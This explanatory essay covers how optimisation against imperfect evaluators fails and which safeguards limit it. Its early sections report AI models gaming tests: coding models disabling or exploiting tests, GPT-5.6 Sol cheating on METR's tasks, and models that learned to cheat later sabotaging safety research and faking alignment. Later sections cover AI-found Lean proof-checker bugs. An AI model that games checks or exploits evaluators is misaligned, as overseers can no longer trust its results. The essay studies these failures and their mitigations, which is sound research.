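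A model that learns to exploit tests can carry this over to new tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, which were not part of the training, but only slightly on the impossible SWE-bench tasks. Models that they had first trained to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, still learned to cheat on both sets of tasks.

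Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025) reported a wider effect. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake agreement with their training. Jose and Stastny replicated the finding with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. They gave the models hints about how to cheat, and those that learned to cheat did so almost 100% of the time by the end. As the cheating took hold, these models also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as one that offered a chance to frame a colleague. Models that never learned to cheat did not get worse.

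The false passes alone cannot explain this. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. They mention another replication in which such an instruction made no measurable difference, so the remedy is less certain than the effect. If a designer trains her planner on an outcome test, bad members of S may therefore cause harm beyond the occasional bad plan.

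### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, cheating made it impossible to put a reliable number on a leading model's abilities. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model exploited faults in the test environment, or used methods that the task ruled out, more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. METR (2026) published three estimates:

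| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, but the estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on which passes count. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it regards 270 hours as far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure.

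None of the three methods can show whether a model that cheated on a task could have finished it honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, and counting it as a success may overestimate it. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The lowest figure also depends on METR having detected the cheating.

### Trained models and exhaustive search

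All these cases concern trained models. A coding agent writes a handful of solutions based on what it learned from human code and from its own training. It doesn't enumerate all possible programs, and nobody has run an argmax over them. The cases show that ordinary outcome tests accept bad solutions and that models people already use can find some of them, but not how often a complete search would end in a bad solution.

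Suppose a function has to answer yes or no for each of 100 inputs, and a test checks ten of them. There are 2^90, or about 10^27, functions that give the right answers on those ten, and only one of them is right on all 100. A random choice among them will almost never find it. But if a programmer who understands the task writes a function that passes the test, it probably gets most of the other 90 answers right too, because she didn't choose it at random.

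The calculation therefore doesn't predict that a trained model will fail. It also treats all functions alike. A search that breaks ties in favour of short programs would do better, since the right function often has a short program and most of the 10^27 functions do not. This advantage would be lost if a program that gets round the test were even shorter.

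## Strengthening the evaluator

Better tests would have caught many of the wrong programs that passed, so a designer might hope to build an evaluator good enough to judge plans she could not have written. It could make some mistakes, as long as it scored every bad plan the planner could find below the best good plan the planner could find. Alignment researchers disagree about whether this is realistic, largely because they disagree about how much harder it is to produce a good plan than to recognise one.

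### Checking and producing

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) claims that in practical research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Asked for examples, he named scientific papers, software, theories in physics and computer chips. Someone who could never design a chip can still run programs on one and time them. He also argued that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one.

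Christiano attached conditions to some of these examples. Software is easier to check if the checker can use the program and its author explains it clearly and writes good tests. Checking a machine learning result may require other people to repeat the experiment. So the checker often needs the producer's cooperation or a chance to try the product.

People's overall views about AI depend heavily on how easy they think checking is. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth reports that if he adopted Christiano's view on this question, most of his other views about AI would come to resemble Christiano's.

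Christiano was responding to Yudkowsky, who argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot inspect a powerful AI's output and determine whether its consequences will be good, because the output acts through a real world that people only partly understand. An AI is useful for planning because it knows things people don't, such as which actions will lead to the result they want. But then they don't know enough to work out everything else those actions will do. If they could foresee all the effects, Yudkowsky adds, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that area.

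He compares the situation to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. Even with a correct drawing, they would not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. They could, however, switch it on and feel the air. Christiano's chip buyer checks a chip the same way, without needing to understand its design. But this kind of test does not show whether the coolant is poisonous, and it is no use for a plan that people can carry out only once.

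Checking a plan also takes time. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* thought people could in principle understand even a plan to destroy computer chips with tiny machines, but might need months or years to make sure the machines would attack nothing else.

### Plans optimised against the checker

Turner and Baker's objection is narrower than Yudkowsky's. They grant that checking a plan may normally be easier than producing one, but not when the proposer knows how the checker works and designs plans to exploit it.

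Suppose an inspector scores 100 possible bridge designs out of 10, and half of them are sound. She gives every sound design 8 or 9 and gives 49 of the unsound ones low scores, but she misses a subtle flaw in the last unsound design and gives it 10. She has judged 99 of the 100 correctly, and if an engineer submits a design at random and she gives it at least 8, it is sound 98% of the time. But if he looks for the design that she will score highest, he will always submit the one whose flaw she missed.

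Christiano expects that someone who tries as hard as possible to make a chip that people will consider useful will usually make a useful one. A convincing fake is possible but harder to make, and recognising a good argument that it is a fake is easier still.

For a limited search, then, it matters whether honest work or deception is the easier way to get a high score. With chips, honest work may well be easier. In *Countdown-Code*, disabling the test took less effort than solving the arithmetic. A complete search finds the highest score no matter how hard it is to reach, so the difficulty of deception offers no protection.

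### Formal proofs

Human checkers make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. For eleven years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, until one of them found the error. A program that checks formal proofs makes far fewer mistakes, and it is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a powerful search will defeat any evaluator.

In Lean, a widely used system of this kind, people or machines write a statement and its proof in a formal language. A program component called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a permitted rule. If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, every step in a proof that passes this check is true, including the conclusion. This holds regardless of how long the proof is, who wrote it, or why.

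A checker with this property is *sound*. In the formula g / (g + b) from the previous section, b is zero, so every accepted proof is good no matter how rare good proofs are. A planner could search every possible text and safely return any that passed.

Mathematicians already accept proofs that no person wrote. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how two AI systems operated by Kevin Barreto, GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, settled a problem posed by Paul Erdős by producing a proof in Lean. Sothanaphan translated the proof into ordinary mathematics so that more people could read it, but Lean's checker could verify the proof without the translation.

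This nearly meets both of Turner's conditions, since the systems found something that their operator had not specified and that did what he wanted. It shows that an evaluator can be safe against an unlimited search without anybody listing or inspecting what it accepts. It doesn't refute Turner's rule, though, because the rule concerns plans in the real world.

### Statements that miss the intended problem

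A sound checker guarantees that the formal statement is true, but not that it expresses what people meant. In November 2025, Aristotle proved a version of another Erdős problem, number 124, in Lean. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem first had to confirm that the formal statement was right.

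The problem was easier than Erdős had intended. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left a key assumption out of the published text. Without it, the problem followed from a known result, which nobody had noticed until Aristotle found the solution within hours. The proof was correct, and Boris Alexeev of Harmonic believed that the formal statement was faithful to the published text.

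Such gaps are common enough that someone has to check for them. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated his problems ambiguously, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, had to work out the most sensible version of each. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests AI systems on 68 formal conjectures based on Erdős's problems. It took 50 from an existing library and used software to formalise the other 18, and Bloom then reviewed those 18.

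This still saves a lot of effort. Once a person has checked a statement, an AI can submit a million attempts to prove it without anyone having to read them. With an ordinary evaluator, each new kind of plan may reveal another mistake in the evaluator.

### Bugs in Lean

The checker can also contain errors, and people using AI found several in Lean in the summer of 2026. On 22 July, the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. As Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) explains, malicious code could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", a false statement from which any other statement can be proved. But the code had to run in the same process as the kernel, where there were already simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that the Lean FRO recommends for checking possibly dishonest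 proofs.

A more serious bug came to light a few days later. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof had no missing steps, but it relied on a bug in how the kernel handled certain definitions. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" and reported it. The developers published a fix an hour later.

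Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports that this bug also worked against Comparator. Nanoda, a separate proof checker, did not have it. But Kumar demonstrated that a single proof can exploit one bug in Lean and another in nanoda, using a nanoda bug that had been fixed very recently. If two checkers have unrelated bugs that each affect one random proof in 10^20, only about one random proof in 10^40 gets past both, but someone who knows both bugs can write a proof that exploits them together. A second checker is therefore a better defence against accidents than against a search for exploits.

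In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a very short false proof that Lean marked as correct. The security company came across the flaw that allowed this while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. The flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text string, and it affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

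These bugs do not undermine the logic behind Lean. In each case the program departed from a rule its developers already knew, so they could fix it. A designer who relies on a proof checker still has to allow for unreported bugs, especially if the proofs come from a planner that gains by finding them.

### Proofs about a garden

A proof consists only of symbols, so rules can cover everything that makes it valid. How well a plan for the flower robot turns out depends on stems, weather, neighbours and much else outside the text of the plan. No known rule takes a sequence of 100 actions and accepts it only if the designer would be happy with the result.

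She could ask for a proof that the plan puts five flowers in the basket if the garden behaves as a certain model describes. A sound checker would rule out mistakes in the reasoning, but not wrong predictions or definitions, which also defeat outcome tests.

The designer can make the model more cautious by assuming that each stem breaks at a force somewhere between 2 and 10 newtons, rather than at exactly 5, so that a proof has to cover the whole range. This makes the guarantee more reliable but leaves fewer plans that the planner can prove will work. She also has to think of everything that could matter, such as a child running across the lawn. The proof checker takes her assumptions as given, so she has to test them by studying gardens.

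### Raising planner and evaluator together

Without a sound rule, a designer might at least try to keep the evaluator ahead of the planner. Christiano accepts that people can probably never build a reward function they would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI optimise as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about training in which the reward function gets smarter along with the agent.

Turner and Baker discuss the same idea, which requires that the planner be unable to exploit the evaluator at any stage of training. They suspect that a human-level evaluator cannot withstand an equally capable planner that aims only for a high rating, and they see no reason why this would change as both improve.

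A planner that draws n candidate plans at random meets nq adversarial plans on average, where q is the share of all plans that are adversarial. To keep the risk constant, q has to fall as fast as n rises. If each year the planner considers 1,000 times as many plans and the designer eliminates nine-tenths of the remaining adversarial ones, the average number it meets grows 100-fold a year.

| Year | Plans considered | Share that is adversarial | Chance of meeting at least one |
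|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^6 | 1 in 10^12 | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 10^9 | 1 in 10^13 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 10^12 | 1 in 10^14 | 1% |
| 3 | 10^15 | 1 in 10^15 | 63% |

The system becomes unsafe even though the evaluator improves every year. If the planner's and evaluator's rates of improvement were reversed, the system would become safer every year. The argument for improving both together therefore depends on rates that nobody has measured for real-world plans. In Rajan's audit, a newer model got past the same tests far more often, but this shows only what happens when the evaluator stays the same.

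People can also correct the evaluator during training, whenever they see the planner exploiting it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that the planner may find new exploits faster than people can correct them, or learn to trick the people. *Scalable oversight*, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, is meant to prevent the planner from tricking them. The paper still rates scalable oversight's risk of exploitation as high, because some plans may fool both the people and their AI helpers.

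### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. This works well if the models make different mistakes. If five models have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average score has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The expected overrating of the highest-scoring plan among a million equally good ones then falls from 4.9 to 2.2.

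Models trained on similar data are likely to make similar mistakes. If the errors of any two models on the same plan have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error of k models is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6 and the overrating is 3.8. Even with infinitely many models, the overrating would be 3.4, because averaging cannot remove the errors the models share.

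The designer could instead use the lowest of the five scores, so that an adversarial plan needs a high score from every model. This works well only if the models fail independently. If they share a blind spot that covers one plan in 10^8, the ensemble accepts at least that fraction of bad plans, however many models with the same blind spot she adds. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

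### Pessimistic reward models

An evaluator can also learn to be pessimistic about the options it scores highest. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, present PET, a method for reward models that learn from people's choices between pairs of texts. PET uses rejection sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This small argmax favours answers that the reward model overrates.

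PET looks for the reward model r that minimises

V_r(π_r) − V_r(π_ref) + β · L(r).

Here π_r is the policy of picking the answer that r scores highest, π_ref is a fixed reference policy, and V_r is the average score that r gives to a policy's answers. L(r) measures how badly r predicts people's recorded choices, and β sets the weight of this term. Training therefore lowers the scores of the answers that r scores highest, unless this makes r worse at predicting what people prefer. Unlike Bayesian shrinkage, which lowers scores according to a prior, PET lowers the scores of answers that a search has selected.

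Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts. Summaries chosen with the ordinary reward model beat human-written ones 32.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those chosen with the pessimistic model. They also trained a language model to maximise the pessimistic score without the usual penalty for departing from the original data. The model departed far from that data and still performed well, so in this task pessimism did not simply force it to imitate the data.

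The gain is modest, and the human summary still won more often. Xu and colleagues also prove that rejection sampling with the pessimistic model does about as well as rejection sampling with any other reward model, as long as the data cover the policy that the other model would lead to. A plan that the designer could not have written may well be unlike anything in her data, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. Too much pessimism can make the planner reject good plans. A designer can also apply pessimism when selecting plans, instead of building it into the evaluator.

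### Adversarial training and Go

In *adversarial training*, engineers search for inputs that fool a model, add them to its training data with the correct answers, and repeat. The board game Go seems a good setting for a robust evaluator, because the rules are exact and a program trains against opponents that try to beat it.

KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, has exploitable weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an opponent to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. The same attack worked on two other strong programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

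The Go program KataGo combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. More search made it harder to beat, but an adversarial attack still worked when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions, far more than it needs for superhuman play. So an evaluator can be excellent on positions that normally occur and still fail on positions an opponent looks for. KataGo had not trained against this opponent, so the experiment does not show how well adversarial training would have worked.

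The evidence on defences in other areas was discouraging when the report appeared in March 2023. Language models remained exploitable even after extensive adversarial training. For image recognition, one of the best methods with a mathematical guarantee could certify 77.8% of its answers against tiny changes to a picture. This fell to 54.6% for changes three times as large, which were still too small for people to see. The best systems without such protection recognised 91.0% of unaltered pictures. The report gives personal estimates of a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transforms the world and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. Adversarial robustness may have improved since then.

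Like an imperfect filter, training that removes only some adversarial plans helps much more against a limited search than against a complete one. Later rounds of adversarial training may also remove fewer of these plans than the first, because earlier searches failed to find the ones that remain.

Lean's developers could repair their kernel without knowing every false proof that exploited the bug, because they knew what makes a proof step correct. KataGo's developers can correct how it evaluates positions it has lost, but they have no practical rule for evaluating every position. They have to rely on the network to generalize correctly from those examples, and a designer who trains an evaluator for real-world plans has to do the same.

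## Limiting the search

A designer who cannot remove every error from her evaluator can still use its scores if her planner does not search for the highest-scoring plan. The risk then depends on where the candidate plans come from and how strongly the planner selects for high scores among them.

### Satisficing

A *satisficing* planner accepts a plan that is good enough, such as the first random plan to score at least 0.9, instead of looking for the best one. It usually stops long before it has searched the whole plan space, so it is less likely to find a rare adversarial plan.

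The threshold alone guarantees little. Turner and Baker object that a random plan above a high threshold might still involve building a hostile superintelligence. As with tied scores under a cap, the outcome depends on how many of the passing plans are good. The definition also doesn't specify how the planner finds its plan, so a planner that searches every plan and returns the highest-scoring one also meets the threshold. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions a related objection that a satisficing agent might build a maximising one, because maximising is a very effective way to pass a threshold.

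### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design that also controls where the plans come from. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of the plans that some trusted source would produce. A *base distribution* γ gives the probability γ(p) that the source produces plan p. For γ, MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. For the flower robot, γ could describe the plans that experienced gardeners would write.

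The planner ranks the plans by score and goes down the ranking until their base probabilities add up to q. Call this top group T. The quantilizer then draws from T in proportion to the base probabilities, so it chooses plan p with probability

Q(p) = γ(p)/q if p is in T, and 0 otherwise.

If the last plan would take the total above q, it gets only the probability that is left over. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so for any set A of plans,

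Q(A) ≤ γ(A)/q.

Suppose that one in 10^12 of the gardeners' plans is adversarial. With q = 0.001, the probability that the robot chooses an adversarial plan is at most one in 10^9. This bound does not depend on the evaluator or the size of the plan space. If the evaluator gives every adversarial plan its highest score, which is the worst case, the probability is exactly one in 10^9, whereas an argmax would always choose an adversarial plan.

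The same reasoning applies to harm of varying size. If a plan's hidden harm is never negative, the quantilizer's average harm is at most 1/q times the average under the base distribution. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that guarantee this bound. Such a strategy cannot give any plan p a probability above γ(p)/q, so it gets the highest average score by giving the best-scoring plans as much probability as that limit allows, until the total reaches 1.

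This partly answers the worry about agents that build maximisers. If gardeners would almost never hand their work to a maximising machine, the quantilizer will do so at most 1/q times as often as they would.

### Choosing the base distribution and q

Turner and Baker ask which base distribution and threshold the designer should use. They also ask how she can make sure that most plans in the top group produce actual diamonds, and whether any threshold achieves this if all plans are equally likely.

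Let g be the share of good plans under the base distribution and b the share of adversarial ones. The quantilizer picks a good plan with probability at most g/q and an adversarial plan with probability at most b/q. The designer therefore needs q to be at most about g but much larger than b. Such a q exists only if the base distribution produces good plans far more often than adversarial ones.

Suppose all 10^100 plans are equally likely, one in 10^14 is good and one in 10^12 is adversarial. With q = 0.001, the robot picks a good plan at most once in 10^11 tries, so it is safe but useless. With q = 10^−14, the upper limit on the probability of picking an adversarial plan is 100, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Turner and Baker's doubts are justified in this case. But if one in 100 of the gardeners' plans is good and one in 10^12 is adversarial, q = 0.001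 works well, provided that the evaluator ranks the good plans near the top.

The base distribution also limits how original the robot can be. Choosing the top thousandth supplies about ten of the 332 bits that single out a plan, and the gardeners' habits supply the rest. The robot can still find a plan its designer could not have written, such as the best idea in a thousand from experts who know more than she does. But it has almost no chance of finding a plan gardeners would write once in 10^20 tries.

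A designer would probably have to train a model to imitate the gardeners. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. A commenter on Turner and Baker's essay warned that updating the base distribution to favour what worked brings the original problem back. Each time the designer trains the base model on the output of a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the guaranteed limit on the probability of an adversarial plan rises tenfold, so 12 rounds raise it from one in 10^12 to 1.

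Repeated choices weaken the bound in the same way. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the robot quantilizes over complete plans with q = 0.5, no plan becomes more than twice as likely. If it quantilizes separately at each of its 100 steps, a plan can become up to 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely.

### Experiments with quantilizers

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee applies by splitting a plan's true value into its score and everything the score leaves out. Suppose the part left out can only be harm, and that this harm averages k across the human demonstrators' plans. The average true value of a quantilizer's plans is then at least their average score minus k/q. If the gardeners do an average of 0.01 flowers' worth of damage per plan, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses at most 0.1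 flowers per plan on average, but one with q = 0.001 could lose as many as ten.

The guarantee is weaker if the score also leaves out benefits. Suppose half of the gardeners' plans trample seedlings, which does 100 units of harm, and the other half water them, which does 100 units of good, so the average is zero. If the evaluator happens to rank the trampling plans higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks a trampling plan and does 100 units of harm. Carey proves that if the overlooked benefits have no upper limit but the harm is limited, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has a guarantee.

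Carey tested quantilizers in three computer games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward without falling, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. In all three games, agents that maximised the score exploited its flaws and did worse than quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation in the hopping game but somewhat worse in the other two. One of these was a pinball game, the only case in which the guarantee applied. The guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's agents learned from a limited number of recordings. There were 380 pinball recordings, so the top 1% was only about four games.

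### Best-of-n sampling

Engineers often limit a search with *best-of-n sampling*. They generate n answers with a language model and choose the one that a reward model scores highest, as Xu and colleagues did with summaries. The language model acts as the base distribution. Each answer belongs to a set A with probability γ(A), so the chosen answer belongs to A with probability at most n·γ(A). Best-of-1,000 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.001.

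Larger values of n can first raise the true quality of the chosen answer and then lower it. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a maths problem are correct, and the reward model scores them above nearly all the wrong ones. One answer in 1,000 is wrong but so impressively written that it scores higher than any correct answer. The system returns a correct answer if it draws at least one correct answer and no impressive wrong one, which has a probability of

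0.999^n − 0.799^n.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 24 | 97% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

Drawing more answers helps the system at first because the sample is more likely to include a correct one. Once the sample almost always includes a correct answer, drawing more mainly raises the chance of including a wrong answer that looks impressive.

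Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this pattern in work first released in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained other reward models on its preferences. They could then measure how the trained models' scores and the gold model's scores changed as they selected harder. Later experiments have often copied this set-up.

### Coverage and reward error

How much any selection method can achieve with a flawed reward model is the subject of a theory by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They measure the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between score and true quality over answers from the base model. They compare the method with a policy π* that gives good answers, and measure how well the base model covers those answers by

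C = the average of π*(y)/γ(y) over answers y from π*.

If 1% of the base model's answers are correct, and π* draws only from these, in the same relative proportions as the base model, then C is 100. A larger C means poorer coverage.

When C is at least 16, every selection method falls short of π* by at least ¼·√(C·ε²) in some cases. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the shortfall can be 0.025 when one answer in 100 is good (C = 100) and 0.25 when one in 10,000 is (C = 10,000). More computing cannot remove this limit, because the average error over all answers can be small even when the errors on the few that matter are large.

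For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²),

where R is the highest possible reward and n is large enough compared with C. The part divided by n shrinks because the system is more likely to draw a good answer. The other part grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, so the average squared error of the chosen answer can be up to n·ε². In some cases the shortfall really does grow in proportion to √n.

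Even with the best choice of n, the shortfall of best-of-n can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the limit for the best methods is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001 and other factors are ignored, these are 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-n does nearly as well as the best methods if no single answer is much more likely under π* than under the base model. This condition is stricter than requiring the ratio of the two probabilities to be small on average.

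Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It aims to give each answer y the probability

γ(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where r(y) is the score and the designer chooses β. The system first draws n answers and uses their scores to estimate the λ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It then goes through sampled answers one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to max(0, r(y) − λ), and returns the first it accepts. No answer becomes more than about R/β times as likely as under the base model, so β limits the search much as q does in a quantilizer.

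With the best β, the method comes within a constant factor of the general limit, and its guarantee does not weaken as n grows. Its actual performance can still decline if it starts out better than the guarantee. The best β depends on C and ε, which a designer usually doesn't know.

In experiments with the language model Phi-3-Mini, Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-n, using n = 8,192, on three sets of test questions. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n gave accuracy 5.6% below the base model's on school maths problems, while InferenceTimePessimism was 0.9% above it. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the figures for InferenceTimePessimism use the best β for each test. Huang and colleagues suspect that best-of-n did well because the answers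 were either right or wrong, in which case the stricter coverage condition is no disadvantage.

### When to stop

A designer who keeps ordinary best-of-n needs to know the best n. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025), average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. The paper calls this theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but the theorem allows all four patterns.

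Their algorithm, HedgeTune, replaces each score by its percentile u among the base model's answers, from 0 to 1. Let v(u) be the average true quality of answers at percentile u. The best of n answers has percentile u with probability density n·u^(n−1), so average quality stops rising or falling where

∫ v(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

In the maths example, v(u) is 1 between 0.799 and 0.999 and 0 elsewhere. The solution is n ≈ 24.2, which matches the peak in the table.

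HedgeTune needs a sample of answers whose true quality has been determined, for example with a more expensive reward model. This is practical for school maths but hard for plans that nobody knows how to judge. The sample also has to include the impressive wrong answers. In the maths example, a designer who checks 200 random answers has an 82% chance of missing all of them, and a designer who missed them would conclude that n should be as large as possible.

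Khalaf and colleagues also consider *soft best-of-n*, which picks one of the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. In one experiment, they altered the score so that it misranked only the top answers. Even when this affected just the top 5% of 60,000 answers, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples onwards. In a set-up modelled on that of Gao and colleagues, tuning either method avoided the decline in true reward. When a reward model was always at odds with true quality, it was best not to use its scores to select an answer.

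### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

Another way to limit selection is to discount high scores for unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. They use its prediction error on a new answer to measure how unfamiliar that answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result. Unlike the pessimistic reward models discussed earlier, this method leaves the reward model unchanged.

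On school maths problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1% with 512. In one example, the reward model gave a very high score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, and the penalty moved that answer close to the bottom.

On a set of harder and mostly non-mathematical problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer was more accurate than either, at 22.1% with 512 answers. Using the reward model's scores therefore reduced accuracy on these problems even with the penalty.

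Yu and colleagues criticise InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative because it limits the selection of all unusual answers equally, including good ones. Their own method makes the stronger assumption that large scoring errors occur on answers that look unfamiliar to the predictor. Their proof that it beats best-of-n covers only a simplified linear case. The method still takes an argmax over the corrected score, so a harder search could find answers that look familiar but are wrong. The experiments use at most 512 random samples.

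| Method | Assumption about the base distribution | Assumption about the score's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | It rarely does hidden harm | The score overlooks harm but not large benefits |
| InferenceTimePessimism | It produces good answers often enough | The average squared error on its answers is small |
| HedgeTune | It stays the same after calibration | Quality at each score percentile stays the same after calibration |
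| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | The reward model is reliable on its typical answers | Large errors occur mainly on unfamiliar answers |

### Conditional sampling and argmax

Some commenters on Turner and Baker's essay doubted that a planner can avoid argmax. The discussion began when one commenter suggested that the brain generates plausible plans and shifts them towards those that seem likely to achieve the aim. This is like sampling from a *conditional distribution*, the base distribution restricted to plans that meet some condition. Another commenter replied that such sampling is basically argmax with a penalty for departing from the base distribution.

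The argument looks for the distribution π over plans that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(p)·E(p) − β·Σ π(p)·ln[π(p)/γ(p)].

The first sum is the average score. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far π departs from γ, which is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. Now define

π*(p) = γ(p)·e^(E(p)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for E(p) and substituting the result into J gives

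J(π) = β·ln Z − β·Σ π(p)·ln[π(p)/π*(p)].

The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*, so J is highest when π equals π*. Suppose the score is 1 for plans that meet the condition and 0 for others, and β is 0.05. The probability of each plan that meets the condition then rises by a factor of about 485 million relative to each plan that does not. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the conditional distribution. The commenter acknowledged that the match is not exact for any positive β, because the other plans keep some probability.

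Someone else objected that the two methods give very different results. Using GPT-3 to sample a long text that praises a company would mostly produce something reasonable, while searching for the text with the highest combined score would probably produce the word "good" 600 times. The derivation's author replied that the divergence penalty applies to the whole distribution of texts rather than to each text, so the maximisation is over distributions.

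In Yoshida and colleagues' calculation for scientific abstracts, the single most probable text was bad, but a random draw almost always gave a good abstract.

The commenters who had disagreed concluded that conditioning solves a maximisation problem over distributions. One of them pointed out that this doesn't imply that a conditional sample solves a maximisation problem over samples. Conditional sampling is therefore not a form of argmax over plans.

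Sampling from the plans that pass a test can still be dangerous, because it is the same as quantilizing with q equal to the share of base plans that pass. If that share is one in 10^12, adversarial plans can become up to 10^12 times as likely as they are among the base plans. According to the source of this derivation, the important cases are those that condition on something extremely improbable. The result might be nonsense, but with a more capable AI it might have large effects on the world.

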